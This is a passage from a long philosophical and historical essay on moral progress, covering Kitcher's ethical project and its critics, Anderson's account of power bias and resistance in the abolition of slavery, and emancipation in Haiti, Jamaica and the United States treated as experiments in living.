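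If the managers of the nursing home gave the worst shifts to anyone who complained about the sick-leave rule, the complaints would stop and the home would be peaceful, but feverish assistants would still be making telephone calls. A ruling elite can suppress complaints across a whole society in the same way. Kitcher says such an elite treats only the symptoms of altruism failures, so its rule is not even part of the ethical project. Buchanan replies that this follows only if the function of ethics is to remedy the failures themselves. But wanting to respond to everyone's wishes for its own sake already looks like a moral commitment, and Kitcher set out to explain how morality grew from something not yet moral.

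In the early bands, remedying altruism failures and keeping the peace amounted to the same thing in practice. Every adult could threaten to stop cooperating, so a band could have peace only by taking everyone's wishes into account. Once some people could overpower the rest, they could keep the peace without considering everyone's wishes. Buchanan asks why remedying altruism failures should have remained the function of ethics after that.

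Kitcher answers by comparing limited altruism to parasitic infections that cause so many serious problems that a doctor has to treat the infection itself. Limited altruism likewise frustrates people in nearly everything they do, so a group can't deal with it one quarrel at a time. He also denies having built equality into the problem. The bands had to attend to all their members because the members did in fact need one another.

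This answers the charge that Kitcher started from a moral commitment, but it does not explain why people who can easily suppress complaints should look for a cure. He says that people all over the world now affect one another, so the problem of the early bands has returned on a larger scale. Buchanan points out, however, that the rich have been remarkably good at protecting themselves from the harms of inequality.

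Buchanan is also concerned about people who can neither help nor threaten anyone. The Nazis called such people "useless eaters", and the modern idea of human rights protects them simply because they are human. A bargain among people who needed one another does not easily explain that idea. Buchanan thinks the explanation must involve people reasoning about their norms, and Kitcher conceded that his book had neglected moral reasoning.

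### Ranking the functions

When functions conflict, Kitcher recommends giving renewed weight to the original one. He wants everyone to have an equal chance of a worthwhile life, including the richer possibilities that ethics has since opened up. He offers this only as a proposal because he thinks there are no moral experts. Adams finds it odd that ethics would have no experts when every other technology does. Kitcher replies that experts can help when functions do not conflict, but only the whole community can decide how much weight each function should have.

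As O'Connor and colleagues read him, Kitcher supports the proposal by appealing to its coherence and its continuity with the history of ethics. But many harsh codes are coherent, and nobody calls the end of slavery progress because it preserved existing practice. O'Connor and colleagues think people call it progress because it fits values they already hold. In their view, people should defend those values with ordinary reasons, such as slavery's effects on the people who lived under it, rather than look for support in the origins of ethics.

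Kitcher gives coherence a smaller role in helping people who already live by norms choose how to go on. Anyone who wants to ignore a whole class of people needs a method for deciding whose wishes count, and he doubts that anyone can supply one. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books in 2012, thinks this is easy: "Obey the leader" is a coherent method, and if the goal is to ease social tension, a fascist could claim to be continuing the ethical project. Real discussions can also go wrong, since voters have sometimes elected fascists. Kitcher therefore appeals to an ideal discussion, a standard he developed further in 2021. Srinivasan thinks this brings him closer to the realism he rejects, because progress would then mean pursuing an objective ideal.

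### From "is" to "ought"

In the eighteenth century, David Hume noticed that writers on morals often pass from what is the case to what ought to be done without explaining how. O'Connor and colleagues accuse Kitcher of doing this when he draws advice about the future from a story about the past. Kitcher replies that Hume's problem arises only for someone who starts with facts and no values. He says people have always had both, and their task is to revise their commitments as they learn more. He compares this to how chemists gave up an old theory of combustion over two decades. They had no formal proof, but historians can follow their reasoning and see that it made sense.

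Braddock and Rosenberg accept inferences of the form "If you want to prevent this altruism failure, adopt that rule," just as they accept advice about which screwdriver fits a screw. But they doubt Kitcher's claim that some rules would survive all further progress. Scientists can expect their theories to converge because the laws of nature stay the same, whereas people's living conditions keep changing. If technology ended all scarcity, norms of sharing would serve no purpose, yet most people would still think them right. In a severe famine, dividing food equally between two people might kill both when one could have lived.

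Kitcher answered with the example of honesty, which will matter as long as people live together and depend on one another for information. His account was about human beings, not "fully self-sufficient angels," who would have no use for ethics. He admitted that one example does not settle whether other familiar rules would last.

Srinivasan thinks Kitcher confuses what causes people to hold a belief with what justifies it. Kitcher explains the advance of women's rights by saying that people learned what women wanted when they were brought up differently, and found that public life and family life could be combined more or less satisfactorily. Srinivasan replies that feminism is justified because women and men are equal, whether or not the results are convenient. Kitcher could say that learning about someone's frustrated wishes both causes people to change and gives them a reason to. But it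 gives a reason only to people who already think women's wishes count.

### A peaceful village

Suppose that in a farming village certain families may not own land or speak at meetings. The other villagers punish anyone who objects, so hardly anyone does, and the village goes for generations without a serious fight. Then the villagers abandon the norm and quarrel bitterly over land for ten years.

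If the function of ethics is to avoid social costs, the village has gone backward, at least for those ten years. Kitcher clearly thinks the function is to remedy altruism failures, and by that standard the village has made progress, because people now respond to wishes they used to ignore. He could call the change progress even if the landless families had claimed to be content, since he thinks people should also consider how someone's wishes would change after a discussion in which everyone's wants were known.

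The philosopher Michael Smith, in *Function and Truth in Ethics*, argues that Kitcher is not entitled to this answer. He thinks the function Kitcher describes is to remedy altruism failures only as far as cooperation requires. On that reading, the landless are the equals of the other villagers only to the extent that treating them worse would disrupt cooperation. Smith's own example is women, and he adds that men might even profess full equality so that women would stop pressing for it. Belief in full equality would then help to keep the peace, but it would be false by Kitcher's definition.

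Even if Kitcher is right about the function of ethics, that does not show how much the village has to change. Buchanan notes that a norm can take account of everyone's wishes and still give some people's far more weight. Letting the landless speak but not own land would remedy some altruism failures and leave others. Kitcher can reply that full rights would remedy more of them, but the landowners also have wishes, and income from their large farms may have paid for the village school. To settle the conflict, he needs his proposal about equal chances, which the landowners can reject.

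Villages like this one may be more typical than the egalitarian bands Kitcher describes. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues in *Morality's dark past* (2012) that since complex societies arose, norms have served exploitation and oppression more than a fair social peace. Kitcher agrees that much of this history is dark and calls it a distortion of the original project. He can fairly say that inequality came late, but the earlier arrangement is not right just because it is older. A landowner could reply that the bands were equal only temporarily, because everyone was weak.

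Kitcher also accepted Buchanan's charge that he had not explained how progressive changes happen. He thought much of the progress so far had depended on fortunate shifts of power, when the voices of excluded people "became too loud to ignore". By his definition, the village makes progress when the landowners begin to respond to the landless, but he does not explain how loud voices would change the landowners' minds about who deserves a response.

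## Anderson on why arguments against slavery failed, 2014 to 2016

Kitcher did not explain how protest changes the minds of people who can safely ignore it. Anderson looked for an explanation in the history of slavery. She presented her work in a lecture at the University of Kansas in 2014, a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in 2015 and a book chapter in 2016. White abolitionists in the United States had argued with slaveholders for decades, using methods that moral philosophers still recommend. Anderson treated those decades as a test of those methods. In the 2015 address, *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*, she concluded that the methods had done little to correct the slaveholders' views.

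### Four arguments and the slaveholders' answers

Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated. No slaveholder wanted to be a slave, so it seemed to follow that he should not own one. Southern ministers accepted the rule but argued that it required a master to treat his slaves as he could reasonably expect to be treated if he were a slave, which meant feeding them properly and not being cruel. They said he did not have to free them, any more than a judge had to release a thief because he would want to be released in the thief's place.

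Abolitionists also argued that all human beings are equal before God, and some defenders of slavery agreed. The South Carolina minister James Thornwell, in *A Southern Christian View of Slavery* (1861), recognized that Black and white people shared a common humanity but still defended slavery. A defender could say that this equality concerned the soul, and that wives and children were also equal to the head of the household in God's eyes but still had to obey him.

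Another method was to ask slaveholders to imagine themselves in the slave's place, which Anderson calls table-turning. The result depends on what people think a slave's life is like. Anderson told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that slaveholders wrote endless volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than the "wage slaves" of the North, because a master would not turn them out when the price of cotton fell. A planter who believed this could imagine being a slave and feel content.

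Finally, abolitionists tried to show slaveholders that slavery was inconsistent with their other beliefs. Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for adjusting principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. This process has to start from the beliefs people already have, and Anderson argues that white abolitionists shared many authoritarian, biblical and racist premises with their opponents. In the 1840s two Baptist ministers, Francis Wayland of Rhode Island and Richard Fuller of South Carolina, debated slavery in published letters. *Scripture in the Public Forum* quotes Wayland's hope that they might agree, since both believed the Bible was a perfect rule of duty. But the shared premise helped Fuller more, because he could argue that a practice God had sanctioned in the Old Testament and permitted in the New could not be a sin. Wayland had to explain why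 the Bible never plainly condemned slavery.

The two sides moved further apart. The historian Alec Ryrie (2015), in *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes an old consensus that slavery was a tolerable evil. As some Protestants attacked slavery more forcefully, others began to defend it as an ideal.

The arguments may still have done some good, because abolitionists who debated planters in print also had Northern readers who owned no slaves, some of whom may have been easier to convince. Anderson's trial shows that the methods did not correct the people with the most to lose, but it does not measure the methods' effect on everyone else.

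On July 5, 1852, Frederick Douglass, a leading abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, told a mostly white audience that he would not try to prove that slavery was wrong, because they had already declared that men were entitled to liberty. He said every man alive knew that slavery was wrong "for him".

In *Deliberation and Emancipation*, Yaure (2018) argues that this refusal was good strategy. Slaveholders treated the equality of Black people as an open question, and their power over slaves let them control the answer. For example, a state that made it a crime to teach slaves to read could cite their illiteracy as evidence that they were inferior. Slavery's defenders could also exclude Black speakers from the debate on the ground that admitting them would assume the equality in dispute. Martin Delany, another Black abolitionist, was less hopeful than Douglass. As Yaure reads him, he thought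 white Americans would treat even a flat declaration of equality as one more premise to argue about.

### Power bias and the case of Condorcet

Anderson thinks the arguments failed because of power bias, the tendency of people with unchecked power to mistake what they want for what is right. Most people who ask for too much meet resistance and have to give reasons, but a master does not. If a moral principle conflicts with what he wants, he can reinterpret it, as the ministers did with the Golden Rule, or tell himself that his slaves are content.

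Anderson believes the same thing happens to groups. When a powerful group decides moral questions by itself, its members mostly hear from one another. She calls this "authoritarian moral inquiry".

Slaveholders had an interest in slavery, so their bias is not surprising. Anderson's more interesting example is the Marquis de Condorcet, whose theorem about majority decisions she had discussed in 2006. Condorcet believed in equal rights for all human beings and helped found the French abolitionist society. In a book published in 1781, he called slave owners criminals and said they deserved no compensation if they lost their slaves. But he wanted to free the slaves very slowly.

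In *Slavery, the French Revolution and Condorcet’s Childhood Argument*, Bergès describes Condorcet's plan to free slaves gradually. Children born after the law passed would become free at 35, and children under 15 at the time would become free at 40. Anyone older could choose, at 50, between staying with the master and moving to an institution that would feed them. Condorcet calculated that nobody would be enslaved for life after another fifty years. He assumed that slaves lived to 65, which was far too optimistic for a colony like Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Bergès thinks few slaves there would have lived long enough to be freed.

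Condorcet wanted to delay emancipation partly because he thought slavery had left its victims like children, unable to look after themselves or their families. He imagined them taking revenge on their former masters or roaming the mountains as bandits. He also feared that masters might take back the huts and tools they had provided. If newborn children were free, he thought, a planter might beat a pregnant slave until she miscarried, because her child would be of no use to him. His plan therefore let planters keep the children for 35 years. He did not consider that freeing the mothers would also have protected them.

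His fear of the masters was reasonable, but he had very little evidence for his claims about the slaves. He also applied those claims to unborn children, whom slavery could not yet have damaged. He addressed the preface to the slaves but wrote in it that he knew they would never read the book, so he did not expect them to correct him, though they were the people best able to do so.

Condorcet understood this kind of mistake. He observed that horse owners believe they treat their horses well because the owners are the only judges, and a horse cannot complain in human language. He thought planters judged their slaves' welfare in the same way. Yet he decided what slaves could do with their freedom without asking any of them.

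Anderson points out that Condorcet wanted women to have the vote and every other equal right immediately. He thought that both women and slaves were being denied their rights, so she sees bias in his willingness to make only the slaves wait. Condorcet could have replied that slavery damages people's minds in a way that other kinds of subjection do not, but that doesn't explain why he was so sure of it. Ignorance is part of the explanation, and class prejudice may be too. Bergès suspects that Condorcet, who had the best education money could buy, found it hard to imagine an uneducated person living freely. Anderson can attribute less of his error to power if ignorance and class prejudice explain some of it.

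The premise was common among abolitionists, and Julia Jorati examines many arguments based on it in *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* (2024). Defenders of slavery could use it too. In May 1791 the French National Assembly decided against abolition after hearing that slaves were in a state of "prolonged minority" and needed their masters' care.

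Other white abolitionists saw the mistake. The playwright Olympe de Gouges, who knew Condorcet and had little formal education, thought schooling mainly taught masters to see themselves as gods. The English pamphleteer Elizabeth Heyrick wrote in 1824 that keeping people enslaved until they could use freedom properly was like keeping a sick man in a plague house until he could enjoy fresh air. Both women had less power than Condorcet and found his premise less convincing, as Anderson's diagnosis would predict. But neither had been a slave, and Heyrick's comparison is the kind of argument that supposedly fails, though it probably worked better on fellow abolitionists than it would have on planters.

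### What resistance adds to argument

Anderson concludes that criticism has to come from below and include action. Niebuhr also thought that power must be challenged by power, but Anderson claims that the challenge can teach people something. She describes three effects of such a challenge.

Resistance makes a claim hard to ignore. A planter could leave any complaint unanswered as long as the work got done. Slaves in the French Caribbean and the American South ran away, broke tools and fought back when their masters attacked them. According to Tam, Anderson argues that this unrest forced the authorities to notice how badly masters behaved, and that the authorities responded by granting slaves some rights, such as Saturday afternoons off and a formal way to complain of abuse. Anderson sees the same pattern in the civil rights movement. She told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that Southern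 segregationists were happy to let people talk forever, and that nothing changed until protesters boycotted businesses and blocked traffic.

Resistance also gives people information they lack. A steady stream of slaves escaped to the North, and no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved, which contradicted slaveholders' claim that slaves were better off than free workers. Anderson calls this "incredibly powerful evidence". It succeeds where table-turning failed because nobody has to imagine what slaves want when they are risking their lives to get it. Slaves who stayed could also provide information. In the British colonies in the 1820s, they brought complaints before magistrates, and abolitionists in London used the case files to press for immediate emancipation.

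Third, people can show by their actions that a norm is wrong about them. Slavery's defenders said that Black people were incapable of living in freedom. Black soldiers refuted this by fighting in wars, since people who can fight a war can surely manage their own lives. Black abolitionists also corrected their white allies, who tended to think that slavery was wrong because it was cruel and kept people in want, and that white people therefore owed slaves sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists replied that Black people were owed freedom and dignity, and they demanded full legal and political rights.

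These corrections are some of Anderson's best evidence. The white abolitionists already opposed slavery and often made sacrifices to end it, but they misunderstood what the slaves were entitled to. More sympathy would not have corrected them, because they thought sympathy was what the slaves needed.

It is less clear that resistance taught slaveholders anything. A colony that grants Saturday afternoons off may only be trying to prevent further resistance. Anderson's account of the civil rights movement has the same problem. When television showed the violence in the South, Northern companies looked bad and were losing business, so they pressed their Southern department stores to desegregate. They could have done that without changing their minds about segregation. Anderson could reply that the people watching can learn even if the people under pressure do not. She wanted resistance to start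 people reasoning "across all levels of society", and people can stop following a norm once enough others stop enforcing it. That is plausible, but then the slaveholders themselves may have been forced to stop rather than persuaded.

Douglass's refusal to argue raises a different problem, because if Black people have to prove their worth in battle, they face a test that white people do not. Yaure compares such tests to a discriminatory airport search, which is disrespectful even to the people it clears. Anderson can say that the soldiers were removing an excuse for slavery and had a right to freedom all along, but people too old, young or sick to fight cannot remove the excuse this way.

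In *Making Space for Justice* (2022), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams gives protesters a larger role than Anderson does, whose account is mainly about how they correct the powerful. Moody-Adams, who also draws on Dewey, thinks that movements are themselves a form of inquiry, which she calls "engaged moral inquiry". Their members discover things about justice that nobody, including philosophers, knew before. They sometimes have to invent words for wrongs that had no name, and writers of slave narratives had to tell a story that the official history left out. A movement then has to convince others that the situation is unjust, that there is a reasonable remedy, and that the remedy is politically possible.

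Moody-Adams believes that movements have taught philosophers that justice requires compassion as well as respect. The Black abolitionists' dispute with their allies fits this fairly well, because the allies offered compassion without enough respect. The dispute also suggests that a movement can need correction from its own members, since racial hierarchies persisted even in abolitionist organizations.

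### Whether one case is enough

Anderson's address drew general conclusions about moral method from the history of slavery in one country, the United States. Slavery there ended in a civil war, which makes it hard to tell how much anyone had learned beforehand. Most Latin American countries freed their slaves earlier and did so gradually, partly to win the owners' cooperation. Tam argues that even Britain, one of Anderson's examples, does not fit her account, because slaves played only a small part in the campaign there and most of the public already knew that slavery was wrong.

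The objection is stronger against some of Anderson's claims than others. If sincere and educated people used the standard methods of moral philosophy for decades and still defended slavery, that single case shows that the methods do not reliably correct moral error. But it cannot show that moral progress always needs resistance from below. Laws now protect animals and small children, although neither group ever organized a protest, and some people changed their minds because of arguments or sympathy.

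Anderson could accept this and make the weaker claim that progress on behalf of animals or children is likely to be slower and to contain more mistakes. People who speak for these groups can misjudge what they need, as Condorcet misjudged the slaves, and nobody in the groups can organize to correct them. This claim would be worth testing, but Anderson went further in the address, where she wrote that mass resistance "is needed".

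Anderson also discussed the rapid change in attitudes toward gay people in a 2014 conversation with the philosopher Simon Cushing, published as *Interview by Simon Cushing*. She thought it mattered a great deal that gay people decided to come out to relatives, neighbors and coworkers who already trusted them. They also discussed Lewis Powell, a Supreme Court justice who ruled in a gay rights case and told one of his most trusted clerks, who was gay, that he didn't know any gay people. The Powell example supports Anderson's view that powerful people lack information about those they rule over. Coming out gives less support to her view that only disruption will make them listen, because someone who comes out to a parent relies on the parent's affection.

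Tam notes that slaves have rebelled throughout history, so rebellion alone cannot explain why abolition came when it did. Anderson answers that the British abolitionists invented the social movement, with its local chapters, petitions, boycotts and published evidence. Earlier rebels had no such organization to carry their claims to people who could change the law. If this is right, a society learns from resistance only under certain conditions, which were missing for most of history.

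### When defenders of an unjust norm protest

White Southerners also organized, boycotted and marched to keep segregation. If protest is evidence against a norm, their protests should have counted against integration. Anderson agrees that pressure alone proves nothing. When Cushing remarked that the National Rifle Association had also learned the abolitionists' methods, she answered that social movements are not progressive in themselves. She suggested asking whether a movement is "speaking truth to power" to tell whether it is likely to lead to moral learning.

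This test gives sensible results when it is clear who has power. Suppose the nursing home drops its sick-leave rule and the managers walk out in protest. They may cause as much disruption as the assistants did, but they wrote the rule, so their wishes were already known. The assistants' protest showed the managers something they had not noticed. Similarly, slaves who escaped refuted a claim slaveholders were making, while a planter who complained about losing his slaves told nobody anything new.

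People often disagree about who has power, though. In 1860 many slaveholders saw themselves as a minority threatened by a hostile North. Anderson could answer that what matters is power over the people who live under the norm, and planters had that over their slaves whoever won an election. But her test seems to work better on particular claims than on whole movements, because some movements contain both kinds of complaint. She thought the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that began in 2009, shared some ground with egalitarians, because its members resented crony capitalism and the power of the very rich to buy elections. She also thought they listened to too few people outside their circle and were prone to paranoia and bigotry.

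Moody-Adams separates progressive movements from regressive ones partly by their origins. She finds that regressive movements often start as a backlash against progressive ones and draw on panic and fear. That may well be true, but it would not persuade a segregationist, who thought he had good reason to be afraid, and being afraid does not make a person wrong.

Anderson's contractualism makes the problem harder. She holds that right principles are the ones everybody could agree to live by. Slaves showed that they could not accept slavery, but some slaveholders could not accept equality and were willing to fight a war to prevent it. If both refusals count, neither slavery nor equality passes the test. Anderson needs a reason to discount the refusal of people who object only to losing their power over others.

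Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, argue that Anderson gets this reason by assuming that all human beings have equal moral standing. They quote her statement that "the key to moral insight is receptiveness to others in their full humanity". They agree with the principle but point out that people have widely accepted it only recently, so its acceptance itself looks like an example of moral progress. If so, Anderson cannot use the principle to judge moral progress without begging the question, which she set out to avoid.

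They also try to support the principle by arguing that norms of equal standing help very large groups of strangers cooperate, and that these norms work best when people accept them for their own sake. This argument gives people who already believe in equality some confidence that the belief serves a purpose. It would have been less persuasive to a cotton planter, who already sold his crop to strangers across the Atlantic while owning slaves.

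Anderson's method probably does need to assume that people have equal standing. But slaveholders usually backed their moral principles with predictions that freed slaves would refuse to work, turn violent and be unable to support themselves. People could test these predictions by ending slavery.

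## Free labor after emancipation as a moral experiment

French commissioners ended slavery in Haiti in 1793, Britain ended it in Jamaica between 1834 and 1838, and the United States ended it in 1865. In all three places, the authorities hoped the freed people would keep growing the same crops on the same estates, and they wrote new labor rules to make this happen. *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson's 2014 Amherst Lecture, treats these rules as experiments in living. Everyone involved agreed that a free worker could no longer be property, but they disagreed about what else "free labor" meant. Anderson argues that the freed people shaped the answer by contesting the terms of their work.

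### Haiti

In August 1791, ten thousand slaves rebelled in the north of Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. Within three months the number of rebels had grown eightfold and sugar production had almost stopped, according to the London Review of Books. French commissioners abolished slavery two years later because, according to The New York Review of Books, they were desperate to contain a many-sided war.

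The commissioners, Sonthonax and Polverel, still needed income from the plantations. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the revolution, they proclaimed the freed people's liberty but also restricted it. People who did not join the army had to stay on the plantations and work for a share of the revenue. The commissioners were testing whether a plantation could cover its costs without whipping its workers.

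The workers soon began to bargain. Polverel offered them Saturdays off if they accepted a smaller share. Many took the Saturdays, and women objected to earning less than men for the same hours. By 1801 Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, governed the colony and used soldiers to keep people on the estates. Later rulers of independent Haiti tried similar methods with less success, because people could leave for the hills and grow food and coffee on small plots. Sugar exports fell from about 140 million pounds in 1789 to almost nothing by the mid-1820s. Exports of coffee, which suits a small farm, fell by somewhat more than half.

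Louverture had lived under slavery and still thought the freed people had to work on plantations. His case fits Anderson's view that power biases moral judgment, whoever holds it. It also suggests that a former slave can't be relied on to speak for other former slaves once he commands them.

### Jamaica

Edward Stanley, the British colonial secretary, called emancipation a "mighty experiment" when he introduced it to Parliament in 1833. Gabriel (2023), in *Jubilee's Experiment*, explains that British politicians wanted a trial under controlled conditions, with observers to record it and judge it a success or a failure. The subjects were some 800,000 slaves, most of them in the Caribbean.

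The main control was apprenticeship. From August 1, 1834, field workers in Jamaica had to work about forty hours a week for their former owners without pay, an arrangement meant to last until 1840. According to King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system*, the government hoped to ease the transition to freedom and to save the sugar estates by guaranteeing them labor. That guarantee made apprenticeship a poor test of what freed people would do with their freedom, because the law fixed where most of them would work.

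Apprentices complained to magistrates, went on strike or left the plantations. One of them, James Williams, wrote a narrative of events since 1834, and campaigners printed it in London. The colonies gave up apprenticeship on August 1, 1838, two years early.

Planters then began to charge rent for the huts and gardens that slaves had used for free, and often charged more to tenants who would not work for the estate. Many families moved to small farms, and many women stopped working in the sugar gangs. Jamaica's coffee output fell by a third in a year, from 117,313 hundredweight to 78,759. By the early 1840s the island exported about half as much sugar as it had under slavery.

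### The United States

Congress created the Freedmen's Bureau in March 1865 to manage the transition for 3.5 million freed people. Jones explains in *The Freedmen's Bureau* that federal officials put great faith in annual labor contracts. They thought contracts would get workers back into the cotton fields and also protect them. Officials were testing whether a signed agreement could replace compulsion.

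The freed people were willing to work, but not in gangs under a man on horseback with a whip. Historians interviewed by PBS say they asked their former masters to let them take responsibility for their own work, but the masters doubted that Black people would work unless watched and threatened. Many freed people wanted land, and some had started farming land that white owners had abandoned, but President Andrew Johnson soon returned it to those owners. Some Southern states passed laws known as Black Codes, which required freed people to sign contracts with white planters. According to Searchable Museum's *Visions of Freedom*, the terms were nearly indistinguishable from slavery. Freedmen's Bureau agents sometimes made planters offer better terms, but some sided with the planters.

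Sharecropping was the compromise: each family typically farmed its own plot of 20 to 50 acres, without the gang labor and overseers that freed people had insisted on ending. PBS describes a contract under which two freedmen, Hughes and Roberts, began work on January 1, 1867. They and their families received meat, a mule, a garden plot, separate cabins, a third of the corn and half of the cotton. But sharecroppers' portion of the crop often failed to cover what they owed for supplies, and debt tied them to the landowner. In 1872 a worker named Warren Jones reported that his employer had threatened to "Ku-Klux" him if he tried to leave.

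### What the sugar figures meant

Americans argued about the British results for more than thirty years. Gabriel finds that abolitionists in the United States measured success by whether freed people produced more than slaves had, and by whether freedom had improved their morals, education and religion. The first measure came from a belief that free labor was more efficient. The newspaper editor Horace Greeley told a crowd in 1854 that a slave could be whipped into planting cotton, but that nobody could whip men into building bridges.

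Antigua's sugar exports supported the abolitionists' case. The island had freed all its enslaved people at once, without apprenticeship. It exported an average of 12,189 hogsheads (large barrels) of sugar a year in the last five years of slavery and 13,545 in the next five. The American Anti-Slavery Society sent Thome and Kimball to investigate the West Indies in 1837, and they reported in *Emancipation in the West Indies* (1838) that Antigua's planters had come to prefer free labor.

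Jamaica was harder to explain because its sugar crop fell by 8,466 hogsheads. One defender of emancipation pointed out that planters now used bigger barrels and that Jamaicans were eating more of their own sugar. Both corrections were fair, but in making them the defender accepted sugar production as the measure of emancipation's success. A parliamentary committee concluded in 1842 that the estates were in distress because they could not get steady labor and had to pay high wages for the labor they got. Many people took this as proof that freed people were lazy, but they could equally have concluded that freed people knew how to bargain.

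Sugar output was a bad measure of how well emancipation was working. Antigua had little spare land, so most freed people there had to keep working for the estates, while Jamaicans could move inland. Output therefore held up best where people had the fewest choices. Output under slavery was also a strange standard, since Jamaica's exports had already been falling then and the slave population of eleven British colonies alone had shrunk by 60,219 in twelve years.

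The same years look much better when judged by what the freed people seem to have wanted. They had left the work gangs, grew more of their own food and decided how long to work. In a later chapter that Tam summarizes, Anderson argues that white observers saw laziness because they ignored what slavery had done. Slavery had left the freed people poor and exhausted, so it was reasonable for them to grow food first, rest, and spend time with their families. The same observers admired men who were their own bosses, but did not recognize that a Black farmer growing his own corn was one.

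Some white abolitionists did recognize him. One asked why anybody should regret the lost sugar when food crops had increased and women no longer cut cane. So even people who had never been slaves could avoid the misreading, though it was common.

### Why the people affected must help interpret

Anderson told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that an experiment in living should establish whether a norm's consequences are satisfactory to "everyone who's living under those principles." She therefore wants all affected parties to help design the experiment and interpret its results. Export figures cannot show whether the consequences are satisfactory to everyone.

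The people affected also know what their own actions mean. A man who walks off an estate may be avoiding work or avoiding an employer, but the estate's books record only his absence. To find out which, someone has to ask him or see what he does next. Planters had little interest in finding out, because it suited them to believe that such men were avoiding work.

The design of these experiments also limited what officials could learn from them. British officials set out to compare slavery with supervised work on the same estates, and American officials compared slavery with work under contract. Neither group planned to find out how freed people would live if they could farm for themselves. Freed people added that option by leaving the estates or refusing to sign contracts, and nobody would have learned how many preferred it if they hadn't.

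Anderson claims that in all three countries their participation produced more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have. The early end of apprenticeship is good evidence for this, although campaigners in Britain also pressed for it. Recent historians support her main point. Gabriel argues that freed people forced an end to apprenticeship and upset the reformers' neat assumptions about what success would look like. *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* is harder on the reformers than Anderson is, arguing that mainstream British antislavery adopted the slave owners' ideas, including the idea that Black workers were suited to sugar and needed white managers even when free. If that is right, many abolitionists shared the planters' measure of success before emancipation had produced any results for them to misread.

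Gabriel stresses that the archives preserve few of the freed people's own words, so historians have to infer their hopes from what they did. They behaved so similarly in three countries that it is reasonable to infer they wanted independence, but some may have left an estate only because the rent was too high. People with a stake in the results also judged them by different tests. Most Black Americans who followed the British experiment cared more about moral reform than about sugar or independent farming, because they hoped it would strengthen their own claim to citizenship.

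Anderson also says that the freed people partly corrected racist perceptions, but the evidence for this is weaker, since many observers did not change their minds when the freed people changed how they lived. Planters and officials in the British Caribbean treated the refusal of estate work as a labor shortage. Green's *Emancipation to Indenture* reports that more than half a million indentured workers, bound by contract to an employer for a fixed term, arrived there between 1834 and the First World War. In 1849 the British essayist Thomas Carlyle was still arguing that Black Jamaicans should be made to work.

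### When people disagree about success

In *The Priority of Democracy* (2011), the political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson defend a theory close to Anderson's. They think people should experiment with markets, courts and other institutions, and that democracy's special role is to let everyone argue about the results as equals. If an arrangement harms some people, their objections alert others to the harm.

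Gunn, in *Getting One's Priorities Straight*, objects that experiments can't resolve a disagreement unless people already agree on how to interpret the evidence. Knight and Johnson write as though each citizen holds a piece of accurate information and democracy puts the pieces together. Gunn thinks citizens instead hold rival theories of how society works, and each can fit the same result into their own theory. When an institution fails, for example, its supporters can always say that nobody tried it properly.

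The sugar dispute largely supports his view. Planters could say that exports fell because apprenticeship had ended too soon, and abolitionists could say that high rents had driven the workers away. More years of figures might have helped decide between those explanations. But planters and freed people also disagreed about whether falling exports were a bad result at all, and more export figures could not have settled that.

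Other parts of the dispute were easier to settle. Slavery's defenders had predicted that emancipation would lead to massacre and famine, and both sides agreed that these would count as failure. Neither disaster followed emancipation in the British colonies. People who disagree can therefore learn from an experiment if they share even one standard by which either side could turn out to be wrong.

Standards can also change during an experiment. American abolitionists had based much of their case on the claim that free workers were more productive, but in Jamaica the evidence on productivity was going against them. Gabriel argues that the freed people's pursuit of wider liberty forced the abolitionists to examine the limits of productivity as a measure. Dewey would have expected this, since he thought people often find out what they want only by trying to get it. Such changes partly answer Gunn's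 objection, because people who start without a shared standard may come to share one.

Knight and Johnson could add that Jamaica was not a fair test of their theory, because hardly anyone there could take part in the argument as an equal. In the early 1860s fewer than 2,000 people could vote, out of a population of more than 400,000. Wider voting rights would have forced politicians to hear what small farmers thought of the estates, and would probably have led to different laws on rent and land.

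Votes alone would not have given planters a reason to agree. The abolitionists who reconsidered their measure already believed that the freed people's lives mattered, so evidence about those lives could count against a policy they had favored. A planter who cared only about his crop could accept every fact about the new farms and villages and still call the experiment a failure. To learn from it, he would first have had to accept the freed people's own judgment of their lives as one of the results.

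## Testing the claim that protest changes norms, 2016 to 2026

Anderson thinks that people with unchecked power begin to listen only when the people under them resist. Her evidence is historical, and a theorist can choose which cases to use. Agnes Tam reexamined one of Anderson's main cases, the British campaign against the slave trade, and explained its success differently. Social scientists have measured how protests, mostly those of the American civil rights movement, affected business practices, votes and opinions. Others have run experiments on argument, which Anderson believes did little to correct slaveholders.

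### Who took part in the British campaign

In 1787 Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Tam writes that until the 1770s only a few clergymen and members of the elite had opposed slavery, and that most Britons considered the trade a necessary evil. The society printed testimony about the slave ships, and its supporters signed petitions and stopped buying sugar and rum. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807 but left slavery in place.

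Anderson reads this as a case of moral learning. In her 2014 lecture she argued that the campaigners told the public how slavery harmed enslaved people, and that their commitment gave their demands moral authority. They also exposed comfortable people to experiences that trouble the conscience.

Tam objects that the slaves were mostly absent from the campaign. Anderson's theory requires people harmed by a norm to confront its beneficiaries directly and as equals, but nearly everyone who signed or boycotted was a white Briton. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, who had both been slaves, published books and helped form a group called the Sons of Africa. But they were a small minority, and Cugoano was an outlier even among abolitionists because he wanted to end slavery as well as the trade. Tam concludes that the campaign represented the slaves but was not a contest between them and the slave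 traders.

She also doubts that Britons had a moral error to correct. Americans who defended slavery often said that slaves were unfit for freedom. British defenders mostly avoided moral questions and talked about the national economy, which suggests that they did not expect to win a moral argument. Some historians think that John Newton, a former slave-ship captain, had turned against the trade before the campaign began. If so, the campaign only made it easier for him to condemn it publicly, as he did in a pamphlet in 1788.

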